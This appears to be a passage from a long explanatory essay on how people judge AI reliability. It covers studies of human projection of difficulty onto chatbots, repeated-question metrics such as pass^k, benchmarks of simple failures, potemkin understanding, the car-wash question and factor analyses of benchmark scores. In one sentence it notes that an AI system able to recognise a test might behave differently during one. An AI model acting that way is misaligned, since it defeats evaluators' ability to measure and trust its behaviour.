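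### Projecting human difficulty onto an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, test a specific explanation. They call it human projection, which means assuming that what is hard or similar for people is hard or similar for an AI. In their model, people use the ability model but put the wrong difficulty into it:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

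A person has λ = 0 if they know exactly what is hard for the AI, and λ = 1 if they assume that the same things are hard for it as for people.

To test this, the researchers needed an AI whose failures didn't depend on how hard people found a question. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so a question's difficulty for people didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

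Next, 911 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of success on ten of these questions, after trying the questions themselves. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its actual success rate. But the estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest, though its actual success rate was roughly the same across them.

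Participants didn't treat ChatGPT exactly like a person. Estimates for a random person fell from 85% to 30%, about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. Much of that gap may only reflect a belief that machines are better at mathematics, since the most optimistic tenth of participants judging humans gave estimates that fell about as gently as the ChatGPT ones.

Participants then saw the result of one more question and revised an estimate. As the ability model predicts, success on a hard question raised their expectations of ChatGPT more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy question lowered them more than failure on a hard one. Difficulty made a much bigger difference for successes than for failures. By the researchers' regression estimates, the typical hard success added about 13 percentage points more than the typical easy success, while the typical easy failure took away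 only about 5 points more than the typical hard failure.

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call human projection an error. Most users know very little about how an AI works, so how hard a task is for humans is a natural first guess at how hard it is for the AI. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid the distortion, but might take much longer to learn anything. This seems to me a reasonable defence of people's initial belief, but a weaker one if they keep that belief after plenty of contrary evidence. The next experiment gave people some contrary evidence.

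### Choosing between an AI and a person

Full human projection leads to all-or-nothing decisions. Suppose an AI outperforms people on hard problems but does worse than them on easy ones. Someone who fully projects sees it do better on the hard problems, concludes that it has more ability than people, and expects it to do better on the easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person never settles on using the AI for only one kind of problem, even when that is the best choice. The person may also settle on never using the AI, because they then see no results that could correct a low opinion of it.

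They tested this with two sets of problems from the same mathematics test. People solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 decisions, 30 for each colour, about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI. After each decision, they saw whether their choice had succeeded. Finally, they chose a person or the AI to do ten new problems of each colour.

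Some participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose example answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others worked with a "black box" that had no human features. At the end, 34% of participants with Morgan gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The best choice was to give blue problems to people and green problems to the AI, which 55% did with Morgan and 73% did with the black box.

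The groups had only 59 and 58 members, so the first difference is about 20 people versus 9. An earlier, larger sample of 309 also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but no increase in the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they told the later sample that blue problems were at grade-school level and green ones at high-school level. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which could have reduced over-adoption without any change in projection. After adjusting for those expectations, the difference was still about 20 percentage points.

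Over-adoption did little harm here. On the final 20 problems, the best choice would get 14.4 right on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people. Even with Morgan, more than half of the participants chose the split that a full projector would never settle on. With clear labels and enough feedback, most people learned that the AI was better at one kind of problem and worse at the other.

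### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

People can also project human ideas of similarity onto AI. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a set of answers that people have already checked. When it fails, it usually gives good advice on a different question.

Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. Other parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally unhelpful, but rated one as a far less reasonable misunderstanding than the other.

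They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the reasonable failures and half saw the strange ones. Confidence in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange failures, and trust fell 75% more. When participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles, 49% of those who saw reasonable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot, only about 15 people and 6 people.

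Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so their different estimates of its accuracy can't both have been right. Users rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful, which suggests that the group that saw strange failures became too pessimistic. Their reaction would have made sense with a human adviser, since someone who answers a question about car seats with advice on baby food probably isn't listening.

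### An experiment in which easy errors mattered little

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with a fork. The researchers arranged for each participant to see one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

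Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. The best strategy was therefore to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them. For a participant who thought the tool had a 60% chance of success and didn't mind risk, the best bid was 30 cents.

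More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

This is weaker evidence against human projection than it may seem, because the bids were not very sensitive to errors of any kind. A bid of 27 cents corresponds to a 54% chance of success and a bid of 21 cents to 42%. That 12-point drop is much smaller than the drop in the success rate participants had just seen, from 90% to 50%. Participants also had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability to write them.

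The expected effect was also small. In the school mathematics experiment, an easy failure lowered expectations by about 5 points more than a hard one. With a reward of 50 cents, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues chose a sample size to detect differences of about 5 cents, so they could easily have missed an effect half that size. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier one, though it counts against any claim that silly mistakes drive most users away.

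Two other findings suggest that the difficulty of the failed tasks still had some influence. Before and after the experiment, participants answered questions about how much AI helps them. Easy errors hurt their opinion of AI's helpfulness more than hard errors did (one-sided p = 0.036, or about 0.07 two-sided). Among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five easy errors also led to significantly lower bids than five hard ones. This second result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

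### Boundaries that match expectations and boundaries that are clear

Anthis and colleagues suggest that two properties of an AI's competence boundary affect how people respond to it. The first is how well the boundary matches what users already expected (alignment). The second is how certain users are about where it lies (clarity).

Users need only a few examples to learn a boundary that matches their expectations. They can also learn a strange boundary if they have enough experience or the pattern is obvious. For example, people rely on calculators without hesitation because they know that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation.

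In the diagram experiment, an AI that failed on the simplest diagrams had a strange but easily spotted boundary between what it got right and what it got wrong. The examples appeared roughly in order of complexity, either ascending or descending, so the errors were grouped at one end. If the clarity of the boundary matters most, we should expect little difference between an AI that fails on easy diagrams and one that fails on hard ones.

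The distinction also fits Dreyfuss and Raux's results quite well. Participants who saw a single extra answer from ChatGPT, or two odd replies from Dewey, had no chance to see a pattern and judged the AI as they would judge a person. Most of those who made 60 decisions about blue and green problems, where the boundary was clear, found it.

But this explanation was proposed after the results were in, and Anthis and colleagues didn't vary clarity in their experiment. The studies also differ in their tasks, measures and AI systems, any of which might explain the different results. The researchers propose a follow-up in which errors either depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or occur at random. If clarity matters most, bids should fall more when the pattern is hidden than when it is merely strange.

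Average bids are also a poor test of whether people learned the boundary. The new diagrams included two easy ones, two hard ones and four in between. Participants who had learned that the tool failed on easy diagrams should have bid low on those and high on the hard ones, while participants who had learned the opposite boundary should have done the reverse. Both could have the same average bid as someone who ignored difficulty. Comparing bids on easy and hard diagrams within each group would separate these cases. It would also be closer to testing what users need to know, which is when to use the tool.

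### Newer models and more experienced users

The AI scores in these experiments are out of date. ChatGPT 3.5's 82% on school mathematics dates from 2023, and the survey's LLMs are of the same generation. If a newer system gets nearly every question in a domain right, assuming that questions hard for people are also hard for it can do little harm there. This assumption will also distort users' judgments less wherever an AI's failures do follow human difficulty.

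He and colleagues found that participants' predictions of GPT-4o's choices leaned towards what they would have chosen themselves. The researchers expect this to continue with better models, because people with different preferences will still make different predictions about the same AI. They are less sure that the gap between GPT-4o and the average person will last, because newer models might close it.

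MIT reports that people may improve simply by using LLMs more, but the evidence so far gives this little support. He and colleagues found no sign that participants with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices more accurately. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that an AI would be right were more likely to hand it decisions about grammar, travel and images, but their AI literacy had no reliable effect on how much they delegated. It could still have helped them choose when to delegate.

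Dreyfuss and Raux propose helping users more directly, with simple disclaimers about where an AI tends to fail, and Vafa and colleagues propose interfaces that show users where a model performs well. In these experiments, the blue and green problems come closest to testing this kind of help. However, the researchers told only the second sample the school level of each colour, recruited the two samples separately, and gave everyone the same kind of feedback. We therefore can't tell how much the labels or the feedback helped.

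The feedback was also unusually good. Participants learned at once whether each answer was right, and the problems had already been sorted into the two groups that mattered, with a coloured border to show which group each belonged to. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a lease may not find out for years whether the answer was right, and has nothing to show which kind of question it was.

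## Repeated and varied questions: whether an AI that is right once stays right

The tenant with a lease sees one answer and usually can't check it. A tester with an answer key can ask the same question several times, then change the names, numbers or layout and ask it again. These changes don't affect the skill the question requires, so a person who has that skill should get nearly every version right. If an AI's success on one version doesn't reliably predict its success on another, we should be much less willing to infer from its bar exam results that it can interpret a lease.

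An LLM can also give different answers to a question with the same wording, because it normally picks each word partly at random from the likely options. One right answer shows only that the LLM can get the question right, so testers have to repeat the question to learn how often it does.

### Right once, right at least once, right every time

Testers use three measures of success:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right.
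- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are right.

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 4 | Right 4 times out of 4 | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | 0.002% |
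| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 19% |
| 98% | almost 100% | 92% | 72% |

A system that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would be in the top row and score 94% on pass@4. That measure suits jobs where a separate check can identify a good attempt, such as writing a program that can be tested. For someone who has to act on each answer without checking it, pass^k is more useful.

The formulas assume that the system is equally likely to fail on every question. Suppose two systems are each right 98% of the time on the same 100 questions. System A has a 98% chance of being right on each question, so its pass^4 is 92%. System B is always right on 98 of the questions and always wrong on the other two, so its pass^4 is 98%. Asking each question once isn't enough to tell the two systems apart. If A makes a mistake, asking again will probably fix it, whereas B will repeat the same wrong answer. But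 a user who knows which two questions B gets wrong can avoid all of its mistakes by not asking them.

### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test that both repeats and varies its questions. It has 544 elementary prompts, some text only and some with a picture. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant for experts.

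The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has an original "seed" prompt and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On the main score, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers. The models had no web search and could not run code. DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

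Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model. The weakest model still scored over 98% on family pass@4, so a tester who counted only best attempts would have seen little difference between it and Astra.

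Astra resembles System B more than System A. It was right on 97.8% of single attempts, so if its errors had been independent, it would have completed 0.978^16 of the families, or about 70%. It completed 92.4%, so the wrong answers, 2.2% of the total, must have been concentrated in some families. If they all fell in the 7.6% of families it didn't complete (about ten of 136), it was wrong about 29% of the time in those families and never in the rest. The true split is a little less sharp, because the testers ran each prompt six times, and a family with one wrong answer in the six can still pass on some sets of four. Users would do well to avoid such questions or check the answers, but they can't tell from the single-attempt score which questions those are.

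Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model that is right on 96% to 98% of single attempts can still fail most jobs that have many steps. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing drops below half at 17 steps for a 96% model and at 35 steps for a 98% one. Because Astra's errors are bunched, a job made up entirely of steps it handles well could run far longer than 35 steps. A job that relied on a family it handles badly would probably fail by the third step from that family.

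### What the exam can't tell us

The results are not a base rate of failure on simple questions. The designers started from widely shared social-media posts about AI blunders and wrote new seeds of similar kinds. They then gave each candidate seed to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the models got it wrong at least once. A seed also had to have what they call "Shock Value", meaning that a failure on it would look absurd. Suppose models fail one simple question in a thousand. This procedure throws away the other 999 and builds the exam from the one that is left. A system could be right on nearly everything simple that people ask it and still have trouble here. (The designers did the filtering in May and June 2026 with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the leaders in November were newer models that had got past most of these traps.)

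Faisal reports that for each seed, at least three of four human raters answered correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models beat that average on single attempts. If the average covers the same seeds, the questions are also harder than the name of the exam suggests. In that case, each seed scored either 75% or 100%, so an average of 90.8% means that one of the four raters was wrong on about 37% of the seeds, though not necessarily the same rater each time.

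That comparison weakens one popular reading of the exam. It would be normal for a mathematician to miscount coffee mugs one time in fifty, but strange for one to miscount the same kind of picture more than a quarter of the time and make no other mistakes. To find out whether people do that, we would have to give them whole families of questions several times. Single attempts can't establish that people are more reliable than Astra on these tasks, although I would guess that people's mistakes are more evenly scattered.

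Kelly and colleagues class 73% of the models' wrong answers as failures of visual perception. The main types, according to Rojas, were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, so a prompt with a picture was about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer as one without. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The headline figure is therefore too pessimistic for someone who sends a chatbot only text, even on questions as carefully chosen as these.

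### Defining a concept and using it

The prompts in a DeepMind family all ask for the same kind of performance. Teachers often go further and infer one kind of ability from another. If a pupil can define a haiku, they assume the pupil can also recognise or write one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why this inference works for pupils and whether it works for LLMs.

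Their explanation is that people misunderstand things in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define it wrongly and get every example wrong in the same way. An examiner therefore needs only enough questions to rule out the misunderstandings people really have.

Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and H is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if any interpretation in H that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*, and no smaller selection from S has this property. An LLM has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f* on all of S but differs from f* somewhere else. The name comes from the fake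 villages of the Potemkin story.

A keystone is a valid test for LLMs if no wrong interpretation an LLM could have would pass it. This is true if LLMs can hold exactly the same interpretations as people, but that isn't required. Examiners know what students get wrong from long experience of marking their papers, but nobody has a comparable list for LLMs. Exams written for people therefore test for human misunderstandings, and examiners won't have thought to test for mistakes that no student makes.

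Mancoridis and colleagues accept that an exam score predicts results on further questions from the same source, but they question everything else we infer from the score.

To see how often the wider inference fails, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to use the concepts they had defined. They failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example meeting certain conditions, and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were shown, which was published as a 55% failure rate on a scale where guessing scores 100%. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce the rhyme, and then correctly answered that its own words didn't rhyme.

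Adding more questions to the test helped only modestly. Models that gave several correct classifications as well as a correct definition were not much better at further classifications than models that only had to give a correct definition. This counts against the objection that a definition alone is too easy a test.

I find the argument about exams stronger than the numbers. Plenty of students can recite a definition they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of errors that no one who understood the concept would make, but they would need to test a group of people on the same tasks to answer this objection. Some tasks were also matters of judgement, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Only 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, far too few to show whether a model that defines a concept correctly is any more likely to use it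 correctly.

The paper's second procedure needs even more caution. An LLM writes new questions related to one it got right, answers them, and then marks its own answers. After adjusting for guessing, the paper reports a failure rate of 62%, which corresponds to about 31% of the marks. In the paper's example, one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. A Claude model correctly answers that the two people are third cousins but, when marking that answer, disagrees with it. The procedure counts this as a misunderstanding because a marker who understood cousins would have agreed. This is a fair measure of inconsistency but a poor guide to how many of the answers a user sees will be wrong.

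The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current systems. The argument that human exams are built around human mistakes doesn't depend on the rates.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a question similar to Anuradha Weeraman's about the repair shop spread across social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. The company Opper AI later tested 53 models, and only five correctly said to drive across repeated attempts.

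The answer depends on an unstated fact, that the car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to salience, the pull of the one number in the prompt. One reply it reproduces calls the question "trickier than it sounds" but still recommends walking.

But walking may not be the wrong answer. People don't normally ask whether to drive to a car wash if driving is the only way to get the car there, so a cooperative listener might look for a reading that makes sense of the question, such as that the car is already there or that the speaker only wants to book a slot. Walking 50 metres is good advice in either case.

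An experiment by Li and colleagues does not quite answer this objection. They took seven models whose word probabilities researchers can inspect directly, and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that took into account that the car had to come along should favour driving at every distance. At 100 metres, six of the seven favoured walking, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their answers changed with distance in much the same way as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs the car. The need for the car shifted the models towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which a short distance could outweigh. We should expect this pattern if salience is the cause. But a listener who thought the car was already at the car wash would also walk when it was near and drive when it was far.

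Their other main test handles the ambiguity better. They wrote scenarios with a hidden requirement of this sort, showed each version to five human raters, and kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on what to do. They also threw out scenarios where either action was acceptable, which left 100. In the scenarios where an object had to be at the destination, as at the car wash, ten models chose the right action only 73% of the time on average. The average was 46% when the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

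Ambiguity can't explain most of these failures, because people read the same words and largely agreed. It could still explain some of the answers to the viral question. It would justify a chatbot asking where the car was, but it doesn't justify recommending walking because such a short drive would be inefficient.

### Right answers from habit

A model can also get the car-wash question right without taking the car into account. If it recommends driving for nearly every walk-or-drive question, it will pass every time. Varying the names or the distance won't expose the habit, because the right answer is still to drive. To expose it, the tester has to change the fact that makes driving necessary.

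Li and colleagues wrote each of their 100 scenarios in two versions that differ by a word or two. In one scenario, changing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. They define selectivity as the rate at which a model chooses the more demanding option when the requirement applies, minus the rate at which it does so when the requirement doesn't apply. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the requirement scores 0, including one that always chooses to drive.

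| | Right when the requirement applies | Right when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 got full marks on the questions where the requirement applied, ranking first of the ten models, but fell to fourth when the other half of the questions were counted. All ten models chose the demanding option when it was unnecessary more often than they failed to choose it when it was needed. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. The models also had to pick one of two options, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use could explain or ask a question.

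The same problem affects attempts to fix the failure. On an earlier set of 500 prompts, Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. The share of prompts it got right in all ten tries rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the paired scenarios, the same instruction didn't change how often it succeeded when the requirement applied, but made it take the demanding option unnecessarily about 5 percentage points more often. The two sets also differ in format and scoring, so the pairing may not explain all of the difference in results. Still, pass^k can't separate understanding from a fixed habit unless the habit produces wrong answers to some of the questions.

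### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system gets every question in a test right. Its failure rate may still not be zero, since a system that fails rarely will often get through a short test without failing. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives qn = 3.0, so:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence

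After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1%. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

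The trials have to be independent draws from the tasks that the user cares about. Four versions of one question are not four independent draws if failures cluster in families, as Astra's did. A model that got every question right in all 136 of DeepMind's families would have given 2,176 right answers, but it is safer to count these as 136 trials. That would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2% of families, and only for families selected in the same way.

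Even a huge sample can't make up for testing the wrong kinds of questions. If Bhatia's puzzle solver had got all 3,000 random boards right, the rule would have correctly put its failure rate on random boards below 0.1%, but the solver would still have failed on a board one move from finished.

The system also has to behave in use as it does under test. Providers update their models, and a system that could recognise a test might behave differently during one. Two further studies of the car-wash question show that changing the surrounding text can also be enough to change how a model performs. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times under each of six prompts. With no instructions, the model never got it right. It got it right 85% of the time when told to work through the situation, task, action and result (STAR) before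 answering, and 100% of the time when the prompt also included a role and details about the user and the car. Even 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the STAR instructions alone and got 100 right answers out of 100. By the rule, this result, which the paper describes as perfect accuracy, still leaves room for a failure rate of up to 3% on that one question with that one prompt. The follow-up also placed the same instructions inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in finished products. The model was right 6 times in 20 with one and never with the other.

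## Comparing many systems: what one test score predicts about another

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against ranking AI systems on one scale depends on how strongly the systems' abilities correlate. Researchers can measure this by giving many systems the same tests and checking whether those that do well on one also do well on the others. The results are the best evidence against the idea that an AI's score on one test tells us little about its other abilities. In some of these studies, abilities correlate more strongly among AI systems than among people.

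### Many scores, one factor

Suppose we have the scores of 100 systems on tests of law, history and arithmetic. If every pair of tests correlates strongly, one weighted total per system is enough to reproduce most of the table of scores. Factor analysis is a family of methods for finding such totals. It treats each score as a sum of one or more hidden quantities, called factors, each multiplied by the test's loading on that factor, plus something specific to that test. With a single factor, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed a single factor, general intelligence, to explain this.

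A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted total that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, that total accounts for this share:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r)/k

If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component explains 62.5% of the variance in scores across four tests but 54% across twelve. With four completely unrelated tests, it still explains 25%. This percentage therefore isn't directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of tests, and the average correlation is often a better guide.

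Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 LLMs from a public repository on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge and mathematics. They had first discarded thousands of other models, mostly near-copies. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% for people.

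Some of that difference comes from the tests. Many of them were far longer than human tests, which makes the scores less noisy, and none covered spatial ability. But when Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation was still 0.63.

The researchers had also removed some questions beforehand because systems with higher scores on the rest of the test were no more likely to get them right. Test designers routinely do this with human exams, where such a question is probably badly written. But with AI systems, a question that higher-scoring systems tend to miss could be a sign of jaggedness, so removing it may have made the general factor look stronger.

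The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, while European history correlated at 0.94 with a mixture of law, business ethics and philosophy. This is weak evidence that AI abilities don't divide up by subject as ours do, because luck probably accounted for many of the differences between systems on the mathematics sets. The average score on both sets was just over 30%, and guessing would have scored 25%.

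In an earlier study of 29 LLMs on 27 tasks, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Their statistical model fitted poorly, as they expected with so few LLMs. Still, LLMs trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), which suggests that developers can improve one ability while making another worse.

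A larger analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 LLMs and ten popular benchmarks. It found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which is close to the ability model, with AI systems as the candidates and whole benchmarks as the questions. A system's single score predicts its scores on the separate benchmarks well.

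In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. The second is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at operating software and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

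Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and take separate work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

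In the deep world, a high general score is a good reason to expect success even at a task no developer considered, but in the contingent world it is a good reason only for tasks like those developers have worked on. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on getting models to write software and use tools, and those models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be whether scores on an unusual new benchmark also follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual.

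### Systems of different ages and sizes

A high correlation can also come from comparing very unequal systems. In a hypothetical pool, half the systems are old and average 30% on both law and mathematics, while the other half are new and average 80% on both. Within each group, the scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and law and mathematics scores are uncorrelated. Across the whole pool, the two tests still correlate at 0.86. If a buyer were choosing between two new systems, their law scores would not help predict their mathematics scores.

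Real data show some of this effect. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to produce higher correlations. (Its summary gives 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Its account of the method has these two figures the other way round, but the gap is small either way.)

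In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) looked at model size instead of age. Across 19 reasoning tasks, the average rank correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48, so size explains part of the relationship but far from all of it.

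Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. In one analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. When Kearns added size to the analysis and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and the ceiling at 100%, two factors, accounting for 41% and 36%, replaced it. However, rescaling alone produced almost the same split, so it seems to explain most of the change. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence that size matters.

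Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release date and analysed four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming:

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
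| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last group includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models began to specialise around then. This is plausible, but the last row covers only four models, and Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm the change. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation, even if the scores are random. Correlations also tend to shrink as models approach full marks, because their scores then differ little.

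### Why a general factor doesn't tell us which questions a system gets wrong

We can use a general factor to predict which system will probably score higher on another test, but it is compatible with any pattern of errors within the tests. Suppose five systems score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a law test, and each gets the same score on a mathematics test. The correlation between the tests is perfect, and it would still be perfect if each system's wrong answers all fell on the questions people find easiest, because the totals would not change. A single system's total is also compatible with any pattern of errors, which is why ChatGPT 3.5 could beat the average person at school mathematics while failing about as often on the easy questions as on the hard ones.

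Factor analysis also misses any weakness that every system shares, which a user could not avoid even by switching from the worst system to the best. If all 591 LLMs had scored zero on some task, their scores on it would not have varied, so the task would have contributed nothing to the general factor.

To learn whether an AI's errors follow human difficulty, researchers have to compare tasks as well as systems.

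### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has done the best-known work of this kind. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of mostly software-related tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures, using the ability model with a task's difficulty defined as the logarithm of the time it takes a person. The system's ability is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, it was about 110 minutes.

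*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out how much lower the horizon is if we ask for 80% success. At the rate of progress METR had measured, a task that AI could do half the time would take another 14 months, or two doublings of the horizon, to reach 80%. The 80% horizon is therefore about a quarter of the 50% one. On METR's type of curve, that gives a simple formula for a system with horizon h and a task that takes a person time t:

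P(success) = h/(h + t)

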